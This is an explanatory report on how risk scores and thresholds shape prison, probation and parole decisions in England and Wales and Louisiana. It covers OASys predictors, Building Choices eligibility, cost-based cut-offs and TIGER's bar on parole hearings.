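# Human review of algorithmic recommendations in prisons and courts: score thresholds, staff discretion and gaps in review rules

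## How risk scores enter prison and court decisions

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or be violent, based on recorded facts about that person. Courts, prisons and probation services use these scores to decide who waits for trial in custody, who gets a place on a rehabilitation programme and how closely an officer supervises someone after release. A score affects these decisions only when a person or a rule attaches a consequence to it. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by some estimates, more than 200 of these tools exist worldwide. The main argument for using them is that people are inconsistent and biased when they judge risk unaided. The evidence cited in the paper, including a meta-analysis of 31 studies, generally finds the tools more accurate than unaided judgement.

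His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which runs prisons and probation in England and Wales, has used risk scores since the early 1990s. Staff completed 476,474 assessments on its main system, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), in the year to January 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025).

### From arrest to release

Suppose police arrest Lee, a 24-year-old man, for assault. The police, and then a court, decide whether he waits for trial at home or in custody. A high risk score can weigh towards custody, which would disrupt his work and family life and make it harder to prepare his defence. It is unclear how often scores affect this decision in England and Wales. *UK*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists bail among the decisions that OASys scores inform. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already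 known to the Probation Service*, by the Ministry of Justice researchers Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025), lists pre-sentence reports, suitability for programmes and the allocation of cases, but not bail.

After conviction, a probation officer uses the pre-sentence report to describe Lee to the court and propose a sentence, and the judge or magistrates decide. The Probation Service's *Interim Guidance on Case Allocation processes* (2026) tells court teams to calculate scores for any reoffending, serious reoffending, violent reoffending and sexual reoffending. An officer who has interviewed Lee should use the fuller version of the serious reoffending score, which includes his present circumstances and is more reliable. If the court doesn't ask for a report, the team runs only the calculator after sentencing, and any risk level it records is only "indicative" until the officer who takes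 over the case reviews it.

As part of the next step, software reads fields in the probation case record, including scores and risk level, and computes whether Lee's case gets enhanced or normal resources. It recalculates whenever a relevant field changes. Setchi and colleagues write that scores are "never the sole determinant of decisions about an offender". That is true here only in the limited sense that the calculation also uses the risk level, which staff usually set. Nobody has to weigh the scores and risk level together to produce the result.

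Prison staff give each prisoner a security category, which determines the level of physical security around them and affects how they progress through the system. According to the charity Prison Reform Trust (2025), a program called the Digital Categorisation Service recommends a first category, and the responsible member of staff confirms or overrides it. The recommendation draws on a second tool, the Violence in Prisons Estimator, which uses a prisoner's age, time in custody and past violent incidents in custody to estimate how many violent incidents they will be involved in over the next year. The estimator supports about 50,000 categorisations and 83,000 recategorisations a year.

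Prison and probation staff also decide whether Lee gets a programme place, and often the score must first meet a cut-off. Many prisoners are released on a date fixed by law. For others, including those serving indeterminate sentences, the Parole Board decides on release, and it reads reports from people who have assessed the prisoner's risk. Prison psychologists write some of these reports under HMPPS's *Offender management* policy framework.

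After release, a probation practitioner supervises Lee. *Managing Workload in England and Wales*, by two senior probation managers (Barrow and Matthews, 2026), describes a new model with seven tiers, each with a minimum and a maximum level of supervision. Statistical scores now carry more weight in deciding a person's tier.

### How recorded facts become a score and a band

HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020*, last revised in March 2026, explains to staff how risk scores are built. Analysts follow a large group of past offenders for two years and look for facts that were more common among those who reoffended. They weight each fact by how strongly it is associated with the type of offence in question; alcohol misuse, for instance, weighs heavily for violence. A formula adds up the weights that apply to a person and converts the total into a percentage.

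Some of the facts used in a risk score are static, such as age at conviction, type of offence and length of criminal record. Nobody can deliberately change these during a sentence. Others are dynamic, such as drug use, housing, work or poor temper control. A dynamic factor linked to offending is also called a criminogenic need. Static facts typically have the strongest association with reoffending, so a large part of a score depends on facts the prisoner cannot change.

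Suppose an invented tool predicts violent reoffending within two years and holds these facts about Lee:

| Recorded fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value, the same for everyone | −2.1 |
| Four previous sanctions, at 0.15 each | +0.6 |
| Aged under 25 | +0.5 |
| Current offence is violent | +0.4 |
| Misuses alcohol | +0.5 |
| Has a steady job | −0.3 |
| **Total** | **−0.4** |

Logistic regression, the standard method behind such formulas, converts a total *t* into a probability with the expression 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). For a total of −0.4 this gives 1 / (1 + 1.49), or 40%. A risk band is a label for a range of scores, and 40% is medium on the bands that HMPPS uses for violent reoffending. If Lee loses his job, the total rises to −0.1 and the score to about 48%, which is still medium. If he keeps the job and stops misusing alcohol, the score falls to 29% and the label changes to low. An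 official who sees only the label would miss the increase caused by losing the job.

If the tool is accurate, a score of 40% means that about 40 of every 100 people with Lee's score will commit a new violent offence within two years and receive a sanction for it. The calculation doesn't show whether Lee will be one of them. A tool that uses different facts would compare him with different people and could give him a different figure, and both figures could be right for their groups. HMPPS tells its staff that the instruments cannot identify how risk factors affect an individual. The instruments also count only offending that leads to a sanction, so they miss undetected crimes and are affected by whatever influences who gets caught.

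Analysts test whether scores are accurate for a group by checking calibration, which compares the average predicted score with the actual rate of reoffending. They also check whether people who reoffend tend to score higher than people who do not. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. Statewatch quotes an official evaluation of earlier OASys predictors, which found that actual reoffending was significantly below the predicted rate and that the scores separated higher-risk from lower-risk people less well for Black and Mixed ethnicity offenders than for White offenders. Calibration also drifts as patterns of offending change, so the ministry has to revalidate its tools.

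The bands need as much care as the percentages, because the same word covers very different probabilities. HMPPS sets them as follows for three of its two-year predictors:

| Band | Serious reoffending | Any violent reoffending | Direct-contact sexual reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 1% | 0–29% | 0.02–0.59% |
| Medium | 1–2.99% | 30–59% | 0.60–2.10% |
| High | 3–6.89% | 60–79% | 2.11–5.30% |
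| Very high | 6.9% and above | 80–99% | 5.31% and above |

Serious offences are rare, and the average score for serious reoffending among people supervised in the community was about 1.6% in June 2023. Someone at 3% is well above average, so HMPPS has good reason to ask staff to pay attention. But of 100 people with that score, about 97 will have no proven serious reoffence in the following two years. Setchi and colleagues write that such offences cannot be predicted with high certainty, only judged more or less likely for different people.

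### Formulas, machine learning and professional judgement

Lee's score came from a fixed statistical formula. Analysts estimated the weights once, and anyone with the table can redo the sum. A machine-learning model also learns from past cases, but it can pick up more complicated patterns, such as a fact that matters only when combined with two others. This makes it harder for people to trace how the model reached a result. Kent and colleagues count among these models the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham police developed and formerly used, and COMPAS, a widely studied American tool.

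When Setchi and colleagues did their research, the two violence predictors in use were both logistic regressions. They tested whether newer methods would predict serious violence better, using records on 274,811 people and more than 1,500 variables. They recommended that the ministry consider Explainable Boosting Machines, a machine-learning method that shows how much each factor contributes to a prediction. The research had no immediate effect on operations.

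In structured professional judgement, a trained person reaches the rating, guided by a fixed list of factors but not bound by a formula. HMPPS staff use this method to set the risk of serious harm level, which runs from low to very high and influences how closely the service manages a person. They start from the scores, consider what raises or lowers the risk in this case, ask how soon harm might occur, and then assign the level. In one worked example from the guidance, a man's score for serious reoffending is medium. He has been fighting in custody and has hidden a makeshift weapon in his cell, but the score does not count either because neither led to a conviction. The assessor concludes that serious offending could happen at any time, which is the agency's definition of high risk.

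The method can use facts that a formula leaves out. But two assessors may rate the same person differently, and HMPPS acknowledges that bias and local habits affect the ratings.

### OASys and its replacement

OASys combines formula and judgement, which helps to explain why descriptions of it differ. The Prison Reform Trust calls it a structured professional judgement tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) calls it a structured actuarial framework, meaning one built on statistical prediction, and says that it does not incorporate AI. Statewatch says that it uses machine learning. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues are more convincing on the technical point, since HMPPS still describes the tool's predictors as weighted sums. This does not settle whether such a tool counts as AI in law.

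An assessor rates the problems found in each section of the assessment, including housing, employment, drugs, alcohol, relationships and attitudes. The predictors use some of these ratings, so a calculated score may partly reflect an officer's opinion of how well Lee controls his temper. The officer who later sets his risk level starts from that score. The Prison Reform Trust also reports that staff copy inaccurate information from one OASys report into the next, until the original error is hard to trace.

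The names of the predictors changed early in 2026. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), which estimates the likelihood of any proven reoffending from static facts such as age and criminal record, became the All Reoffending Predictor. Court teams were using the new names by February, and HMPPS rewrote its risk guidance to match in March. Some documents, including the UK government's *Technical guide to proven reoffending*, still use the old name.

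OASys itself is being replaced more slowly. Its successor is a digital service called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS). The ministry began to pilot a prototype in December 2024 and aimed for a national rollout in 2026. By October 2025 the minister Richards (2025), in *Administration of Justice*, was promising only that "elements" would roll out from March 2026. The UK government's digital roadmap lists only one part of ARNS as launched nationally, the sentence plan, which launched in April 2026. The March guidance still required staff to use OASys to assess risk. OASys was still the main risk assessment in August 2026, when the Ministry of Justice (2026) announced a £19 million contract, running to August 2029, to build further parts of a service that "will replace OASys". The roadmap has entries up to September 2026 and plans into 2027, but none of them mention switching OASys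 off.

### Why a high score can bring help

Probation services use risk scores to allocate help as well as to restrict people. Under the risk-need-responsivity principle, people at higher risk of reoffending get the most intensive help. That help should target criminogenic needs, such as Lee's drinking, and suit the person's abilities, motivation and circumstances. Barrow and Matthews list the principle among the foundations of the new supervision tiers. Clinks, an organisation that supports charities working in criminal justice, reports that from October 2026 the intensity of supervision depends on risk, need and likelihood of reoffending, so that resources reach the people who pose the highest risk.

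Under the principle, a high score qualifies Lee for a programme and frequent contact with an officer, but it also counts against him when staff set his security category or the Parole Board considers his release. With a low score, he may move to an open prison sooner but get less help with drinking. OASys combines risk and needs assessment in one document, while Kent and colleagues separate risk assessment, which is meant to prevent harm, from needs assessment, which is meant to identify interventions that would benefit the person.

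Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now runs a social enterprise, told Statewatch that fellow inmates warned against talking too freely about risk factors, because a person could lose privileges and the chance of parole by being honest. The Ministry of Justice is concerned about the same incentive and refuses to publish the OASys manual because it says people who knew the exact criteria might shape their answers to score lower.

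## How a threshold turns a score into a gate

A threshold, or cut-off, is the score at which a person moves from one treatment or category to another. It becomes a gate when a rule makes access to a programme, hearing or status depend on it, as in Louisiana, where a prisoner's score can rule out a parole hearing.

Choosing a threshold is a policy decision that statistics cannot settle. Lee's score of 40% for violent reoffending may be accurate, but policy determines whether it is high enough to put him on a course or hold him in custody. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how many people the service can treat. Officials can also set no threshold. According to HMPPS's June 2025 list of accredited programmes (courses it runs or approves to reduce reoffending), the Thinking Skills Programme is for people at medium or high risk, but the Healthy Sex Programme is for men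 with a sexual conviction whatever their risk of sexual reoffending.

### Weighing two kinds of error

Suppose a probation service must either act, for instance by requiring someone to take a course, or leave that person alone. It can act on someone who would not have reoffended, at a cost *A*, or fail to act on someone who goes on to reoffend, at a cost *B*. In this simple version, correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability of reoffending, then:

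- the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *A*
- the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *B*

Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *B*. Solving for *p* gives the cost rule: act when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*), which is the cost of acting wrongly divided by the sum of the two error costs. Only the ratio between the costs matters:

| View of the two errors | *A* | *B* | Threshold | Lee, at 40% |
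|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a reoffender is four times as bad | 1 | 4 | 20% | Act |
| Both are equally bad | 1 | 1 | 50% | Leave alone |
| Acting wrongly is three times as bad | 3 | 1 | 75% | Leave alone |

Lee would lose some of his evenings to an unnecessary course, but he could lose his job and his home if he were held in custody unnecessarily. The same 40% can therefore justify the course without justifying custody, so an agency that uses one cut-off for both has probably set it wrong for at least one of them.

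The formula can also be used in reverse to work out the weighting a threshold implies. HMPPS's high band for serious reoffending starts at 3%. An official who follows the formula and acts at 3% is treating a missed serious offence as about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention (97 divided by 3), though they may never have thought about that ratio.

The calculation so far assumes that acting prevents the offence, but a course prevents only some offences at best. In an invented example, a place costs £2,500, a new offence does £50,000 of harm, and the course prevents one in ten of the offences participants would otherwise commit. The expected saving is *p* × 0.1 × £50,000, which covers the cost of the place once *p* reaches 50%. If the course prevents one offence in five, the threshold falls to 25%. If it prevents one in twenty, the threshold rises to 100%, so in practice no score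 is high enough to justify a place.

A sensible threshold therefore needs evidence about the course as well as the person. The published trial of Building Choices, the programme HMPPS has introduced to replace several older ones, did not provide enough evidence about the course. Love, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *The Next Generation of Accredited Offending Behaviour Programmes*, followed 78 people who started the programme and judged it promising. But they measured changes in skills and motivation without a comparison group, so they could not estimate how many offences it prevents.

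### When places run out

A service with too few places often uses a capacity rule instead. Staff rank people by score and fill the places from the top, and the threshold is the score of the last person to get in.

Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 300 score 60 or more, 200 score between 50 and 59, and 200 score between 40 and 49. If the service has 500 places, the threshold is 50. If it loses 200 places, the threshold rises to 60, and everyone who scored between 50 and 59 loses access although nothing about them has changed. If the service had also used the cost rule and found a place worthwhile for anyone scoring 40 or more, it would now have 400 people it wanted to treat but could not. A published threshold of 60 hides that shortage because it makes those 400 people look unsuitable.

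Probation in England and Wales has had this problem on a large scale. In February 2025 the Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that about 13,000 accredited programmes had not taken place in the three years to March 2024 because the Probation Service could not deliver them in time. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), she asked the service to prioritise people with a higher risk of reoffending. Those who missed their course would stay under supervision and still have to meet all their other requirements.

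Capacity also affects who gets supervision. Under the October 2026 reforms, active supervision stops for some released prisoners in the last part of their sentence, but continues to the end for those whom probation assesses as most likely to reoffend, according to *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice* by the Chief Probation Officer, Thornden-Edwards (2026). Someone has to set the threshold for "most likely", and a lower threshold means more people to supervise while the service is trying to cut workloads by 25% by April 2027, as Barrow and Matthews report.

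Researchers have found similar rationing in Australia. In an interview with Stokes (2025), *Rethinking Risk Assessments in Prison Settings*, Emma Russell of La Trobe University described speaking to workers who help people prepare for release. They said many people cannot get support after prison unless an assessor rates them high risk, and most blamed tight budgets. Almost all wanted prisoners to learn what support exists and decide for themselves whether they need it. That would show how many people want help, which a cut-off hides. It would not settle who gets help when places run short, a problem Russell would address with more funding.

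The number of places is also a decision, and under a capacity rule, adding places lowers the threshold. In summer 2026 the Ministry of Justice (2026) advertised four jobs at The Verne, a prison in Dorset, to set up a second Building Choices team because demand for places was so high.

### How people qualify for Building Choices

Building Choices teaches people to manage emotions, solve problems and maintain healthy relationships. The moderate-intensity version has 21 group sessions and five individual ones, and the high-intensity version has 46 and six. A briefing from April 2025, HMPPS's *The Next Generation of Accredited Programmes* (2025), sets out two tests for the moderate version, one of risk and one of need. A person passes the risk test with any one of these results:

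| Assessment | What it covers | Qualifying result |
|---|---|---|
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) | Any proven reoffending | 50–74% |
| OASys Violence Predictor (OVP) | Violent reoffending | 30–59% |
| OASys Sexual reconviction Predictor (OSP) | Sexual reoffending | Medium |
| Risk of Serious Recidivism (RSR) | Serious reoffending | 1–2.99%, only for people with no OSP score |
| Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA) | Domestic abuse, rated by structured professional judgement | Medium |

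The gate is wide because meeting any one threshold is enough. Someone who scores 35% on OGRS misses the OGRS threshold but can still qualify with a violence score of 30%.

The need test uses the Programme Needs Identifier, which measures the criminogenic needs the programme addresses from existing OASys data. A total of 3 to 8 counts as medium or high need and meets the programme's need requirement. Staff normally look for an alternative for someone who scores 0 to 2, but in domestic abuse cases a person with low need can still be admitted with a medium SARA rating. Three of the 78 people in the trial were admitted this way.

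Love and colleagues found that staff had applied the criteria correctly, but five people in the community with high needs still joined moderate-intensity groups because probation did not run the high-intensity version. Some court staff who tried out the new assessment called it a "tick box" exercise that limited their judgement, while others thought the structure helped less experienced colleagues.

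For someone awaiting sentence in the community, this gate comes before the judge's decision. The Sentencing Council's *Imposition 2025* tells courts that an accredited programme must be recommended by the Probation Service, after it has assessed the offender against the eligibility criteria. Probation staff make that recommendation after using a tool called the Effective Proposal Framework. An earlier gate can prevent the assessment. HMPPS's *Probation Court Services Policy Framework* (2026) allows a short "verification report" in low-risk, low-complexity cases with no significant rehabilitative needs. This report covers only punishments such as unpaid work or a curfew, so it cannot lead to a place on a programme.

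### The tighter rules of February 2025

Two days after Mahmood's statement, HMPPS narrowed entry to its existing programmes for people whom courts were about to sentence. The HMPPS briefing describes the change as a short-term measure to relieve pressure on probation. It set three rules:

- Where domestic abuse was a factor and the SARA rating was medium or above, the person also needed an RSR score of 3% or more, an OGRS score of 50% or more, or a high or very high risk of serious harm.
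- Where the person had committed a sexual offence and had a qualifying OSP score, the same extra condition applied.
- Everyone else needed an OGRS score of 50% or more *and* either an RSR score of 3% or more or a high or very high risk of serious harm.

Suppose Lee has an OGRS score of 52%, an RSR score of 2% and a medium risk of serious harm. The outcome depends on which rule staff apply:

| Rule | Result for Lee | Reason |
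|---|---|---|
| Building Choices, moderate intensity | Passes the risk test | OGRS is between 50% and 74% |
| February 2025, general rule | Fails | RSR is below 3% and risk of harm is only medium |
| February 2025, domestic abuse rule | Passes if SARA is medium or above | OGRS of 50% or more is enough |

To take Building Choices, Lee would also need to score at least 3 on the needs test. Under the general rule of February 2025, his needs would not be considered. He would be ineligible if he had hit a stranger, but the same three figures would make him eligible if he had hit his partner and an assessor rated him medium on SARA. HMPPS may have had good reasons to protect places for domestic abuse cases, but doing so requires a judgement about which offences matter most, which cannot be derived from a risk score.

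The two sets of criteria governed different programmes, so they do not show that HMPPS changed its mind about people like Lee. The February rules applied to the older courses, such as the Thinking Skills Programme. HMPPS's *Judicial Brochure* told judges that Building Choices was for people at medium risk or above, and gave its start date in the community as 1 April 2025 in London, the East of England, and Kent, Surrey and Sussex. On that reading, Lee could have qualified in London that April and been ineligible in a region that still ran the older courses. This is somewhat uncertain, because the briefing also describes "all new orders" as subject to the tighter rules.

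### Which criteria apply now

By August 2026 Building Choices had replaced several of the older programmes, so its criteria probably matter most. The February 2025 rules had no stated end date, but they serve no purpose where the courses they governed have closed.

The numbers are less certain because RSR, like OGRS, changed early in 2026. HMPPS's *Probation Court Services Policy Framework* (2025) still used RSR, but the February 2026 edition uses the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor. The new edition advises staff to calculate the All Reoffending Predictor, the successor to OGRS, before they interview a defendant, because that score "informs suitability for accredited programmes". The passage gives no qualifying figure. The April 2025 figures appear to be the latest that HMPPS has published.

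Carrying the old cut-offs over to the new tools may admit a different group of people. Barrow and Matthews's timeline for 2026 includes a new "OGRS4 generation" of predictors. If the formula has changed along with the name, some people who scored 52% on the old scale will score 48% on the new one and fall below a threshold of 50%. HMPPS could avoid confusion by publishing each current cut-off with the name of its tool.

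### What a line does to people close to it

If two people can qualify only through OGRS, and one scores 49% and the other 50%, only one of them can take the course. If the tool is accurate, the difference between them amounts to one extra reoffender in every 100 people. Someone who scores 74% gets the same result as the person at 50%, despite a much larger difference in risk. Any cut-off on a continuous scale has this effect, and moving it only changes who is affected. Two equally accurate models can also put the same person on opposite sides of the cut-off.

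Small errors in the record matter most when a person's score is near the threshold. In the invented tool from the previous section, Lee's violence score fell from 40% to 29% when he stopped misusing alcohol. If his only way into a programme is to score at least 30%, this improvement makes him ineligible. Suppose a clerk then enters one of his four previous sanctions twice. The extra 0.15 raises his total from −0.9 to −0.75 and his score to 32%, which makes him eligible again. If he had still been drinking, the same mistake would have raised his score from 40% to 44% without affecting his eligibility. An agency with limited staff to check its data should therefore start with people near the threshold.

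Staff and participants told Love and colleagues that some OASys assessments were overdue for an update, which could make the needs score unreliable. Prison staff should update assessments every two years for people with more than two years left on a fixed sentence, and every three years for those on indeterminate sentences, so even an assessment that is on schedule can be old. A prisoner can apply for a new review or make a formal complaint, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018), an information sheet updated in February 2026. But Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports that prisoners have been unable to correct false entries.

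Software can introduce errors too. The Probation Service warns court staff to lock an OASys assessment before they update the risk level in the separate case record. Otherwise, an old and incorrect level can overwrite the new one. Under the general rule of February 2025, replacing "high" with an outdated "medium" would have excluded anyone whose RSR score was below 3%.

Even a correct score can go out of date. One person in the Building Choices trial qualified at medium risk when staff made the referral, had dropped to low risk by the start of the course, and began it anyway. The published criteria listed above do not set the date on which the score counts, and for people near a threshold, the choice of date can decide whether they qualify.

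### Comparing people on either side

Because a cut-off is arbitrary, researchers can use it to estimate the effect of treatment. People who score just below it closely resemble people who score just above it, but the two groups receive different treatment. If their later outcomes differ sharply, the treatment is a likely cause. In this method, called regression discontinuity, researchers plot the outcome against the score, fit a trend on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the two trends at the threshold.

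The method works only if staff cannot adjust scores precisely enough to move people across the threshold, and if nothing else relevant changes at that score. Researchers check the first condition by looking for an unusual cluster of scores just past the threshold, and the second by testing whether age, criminal record or other background facts also change abruptly there. Tools such as OASys could fail the first condition, because some of the ratings come from officers who may know what result a person needs.

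The method also needs many people close to the threshold. Suppose 50 of 100 people just below it are rearrested, compared with 60 of 100 just above it. The gap is 10 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the treatment might have had no effect or even reduced rearrests.

Keith Chen and Jesse Shapiro (2007) used this approach in *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* The US Federal Bureau of Prisons gave prisoners a score that largely determined their security level. Chen and Shapiro compared a sample of people released in 1987 whose scores fell on either side of the cut-off between minimum security and the stricter levels. Prisoners held in stricter conditions were no less likely to reoffend, and the estimates suggested they may have been more likely to.

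The sample was small, so the evidence for a possible increase is much weaker than the evidence that there was no clear benefit. The result also applies only to prisoners near that cut-off in federal prisons of the 1980s, so it cannot show what would happen if the Bureau moved its most dangerous prisoners to minimum security. But it challenges the assumption behind many security thresholds that stricter treatment at least does not make later behaviour worse. If stricter conditions do increase reoffending, a prisoner who scores just over the line becomes a greater risk because of the classification. The cost rule would then need to count that harm as a cost of acting.

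In *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018), Bo Cowgill studied judges in Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Cowgill compared defendants whose underlying scores were close together but fell on different sides of a boundary between labels. Those just above the boundary spent longer in jail before trial. Since the defendants were otherwise similar, the judges were probably responding to the label.

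The finding comes from one county and concerns defendants with scores near the boundaries, so it does not measure how much COMPAS influenced decisions about everyone else. It also does not show whether the longer detention prevented any crime. No rule required judges to follow the score, but the threshold still changed how long people spent in jail.

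## How much discretion a gate leaves to staff

The judges in Broward County were free to disregard a COMPAS label. Prison and probation staff often have less freedom, and some have none. A gate is binding if staff cannot set it aside in an individual case. An advisory recommendation leaves the decision-maker free to follow it or not. Many systems fall between the two and allow overrides subject to conditions. An override is a decision that departs from the score, band or recommendation. An upward override makes the outcome more restrictive, and a downward override makes it less restrictive.

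The table runs from the most binding system to the least, except that Michigan comes last because its rules on overrides are not public.

| System | Who may depart from the output | Grounds | Paperwork | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana parole (TIGER) | Nobody | None | None | Nobody |
| US federal prisons (PATTERN) | The warden, if the prisoner petitions | Three findings set by law | A petition and a decision on it | The prison service, if the prisoner files a grievance |
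| Effective Proposal Framework, England and Wales | The probation practitioner | Professional judgement | A written rationale for choices outside the shortlist | The practitioner's manager and a national team |
| Digital Categorisation Service, England and Wales | The member of staff who decides the category | Wider information about the prisoner | Unclear | Line managers, and outside bodies if the prisoner complains |
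| Michigan classification pilot | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Louisiana's binding gate

TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry, is a risk score for people in Louisiana's prisons. Since 1 August 2024, prisoners there can get parole only with a low-risk rating from a validated tool approved by the head of the corrections department. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists the other conditions: three years without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release programming where the prison offers it, drug treatment if applicable, and a course such as literacy or job skills. The parole panel must also vote unanimously.

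A prisoner can work towards all of those other conditions, but has little influence over the rating. ProPublica, working with the local newsroom Verite News, reported in April 2025 that TIGER mostly counts past facts, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. It does not count anything a prisoner has done in prison to rehabilitate themselves. Yet the parole board tells prisoners in its guidelines, quoted in The Lens' *Hearing at Loyola gives a rare look ‘behind the curtain’* (2026), that therapy and hard work will improve their chances of impressing the board as a low risk.

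The Act makes a low rating a condition for granting parole, but officials apply it before any hearing takes place. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), prisoners must meet the corrections department's requirements, including its risk thresholds, before they can get a hearing date. The board's policy, *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024), says it has "no authority in determining when an inmate is eligible". Board members therefore never see the cases in which they might question a disqualifying score.

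Two men with similar criminal histories and the same moderate rating had very different experiences of this system. One of them, Alonzo Allen, was serving 40 years for carrying a gun and drug offences, and his parole had been revoked twice. At his hearing in 2021, the prison warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong about him. The board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica spoke to him almost four years later, he was sober, was driving trucks full time and had not broken the terms of his parole.

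Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind, using a wheelchair and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible. One reason for his rating was an old parole violation for drinking and staying out after curfew.

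Allen's success does not prove that his TIGER rating was wrong, since someone rated moderate risk can still stay out of trouble. But his hearing gave him a chance that Alexander never had, to present evidence that the score leaves out. Even before 2024, a hearing did not guarantee that such evidence would make a difference, since former board members told ProPublica that some of their colleagues refused everyone with a moderate or high rating.

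Justia's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) shows that the rating was already a condition of one route to parole before 2024. The text of *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which became the Act, suggests that the earlier law required a low rating for release by majority vote but let a unanimous panel release someone without one. The Act requires both a low rating and a unanimous vote before any prisoner can be paroled.

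### From allocating services to barring hearings

TIGER came out of a federal initiative in 2014 to help states reduce their prison populations. Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with the corrections department, using a $1.75 million grant. One of its creators, the lawyer Keith Nordyke, told ProPublica that the plan was to give the highest-risk prisoners extensive counselling, therapy and job training, in line with the risk-need-responsivity principle.

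ProPublica reports that TIGER was never intended to decide individual parole cases. However, LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) describes it as a guide to who should get parole, and says that law students cited low scores when they argued for a client's release. Its use in parole decisions was therefore well established by 2021. Using it to prevent a hearing was new, and seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state automatically excludes large parts of its prison population in this way.

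LSU also reported that TIGER was at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced. The developers used records of more than 100,000 people released over 15 years. But an overall accuracy rate does not show how many people the rule excludes by mistake. Suppose a tool rates 500 people as low risk and 500 as higher risk, and is right about 800 of the 1,000. All 200 mistakes could be in the higher-risk group, in which case 40% of the people kept from a hearing would not have reoffended.

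About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating when ProPublica investigated, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) describes a companion law that ends parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024. The score rule therefore mainly affects people who committed their offences before that date, a group that should shrink over time.

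The rule may also affect Black prisoners more than others. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, told ProPublica that Black people use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people but are arrested and convicted for it more often, so a tool that counts drug convictions reproduces that disparity. She made a similar point about work history and poverty. Her argument is based on the tool's inputs, and to measure the effect, researchers would need to compare ratings and later reoffending for each group.

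### How much the score rule reduced parole

Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. A later ProPublica analysis, published in January 2026, found that the board released 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the previous two. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. The board's annual report shows a small recovery within Landry's first two years, from 71 paroles in 2024 to 114 in 2025.

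The score rule caused only part of this fall. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) notes that hearings did not resume under the new board until 20 March 2024, because new members were in training. The board's director also points out that a 2017 reform had released many of the people easiest to parole, leaving a population with more violent and sexual offences. The 2024 Act also tripled the period of good conduct prisoners need and required unanimous votes.

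The board's parole grant rate helps to separate these causes. About half of the people who had a hearing before Landry took office were released, compared with just over a quarter afterwards. Removing the higher-risk applicants should by itself have raised that share, so the new members and the unanimity rule probably account for much of the fall in releases.

The most direct evidence of the rule's effect is that it cancelled at least 70 hearings between 1 August and 13 December 2024. This figure undercounts the people affected because it leaves out anyone who never got a hearing date.

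Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended it as a way to make parole more efficient, saying that unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. But the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016, which gives his claim little support. A backlog could still have existed if the board's capacity fell even faster, but the state could then have addressed McMath's complaint by hearing low-risk prisoners first and the others later, without excluding anyone.

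Hawaii uses a low risk score to speed up release. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025), a Prison Policy Initiative review of 35 states, reports that Hawaii's parole board must release an applicant rated low risk unless certain criteria apply or the board can show good cause to refuse. Louisiana also attaches legal consequences to a low-risk rating. In Hawaii, the rating means the board must justify a refusal, and people without it can still apply.

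### Discretion that remains in Louisiana

The Act took away the board's power to release people above low risk but left it free to refuse everyone else. It also lets the board withdraw a grant of parole for any reason it considers appropriate until the prisoner leaves custody. Tyrone Charles had spent three decades in prison for an armed robbery he committed at about 20. He had a hearing in July 2025, so he had presumably met the risk threshold. One of the three members voted against him, and he stayed in prison.

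Some discretion has moved to the corrections department. The Act does not name TIGER or define what probability of reoffending counts as low. The department's secretary approves the tool, and a different tool or cut-off would open or close the gate for many people at once. The Act gives no one, including the secretary, the power to make an exception for one person.

A prisoner denied parole at a hearing can ask the board to reconsider on limited grounds, although the board's guide *What is Parole?* says parole decisions cannot be appealed. A prisoner excluded by a score has no board decision to reconsider. The main alternative is to ask for a shorter sentence, which requires four votes from the Board of Pardons and then the governor's approval. The board expects more of these applications as the parole rules take full effect.

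Many people excluded by the score will leave prison before the end of their sentence anyway, because Louisiana law requires early release for those who have earned enough "good time". The board has started to review the risks and needs of each person in this group to set suitable supervision conditions, but not to decide whether they are safe to release sooner.

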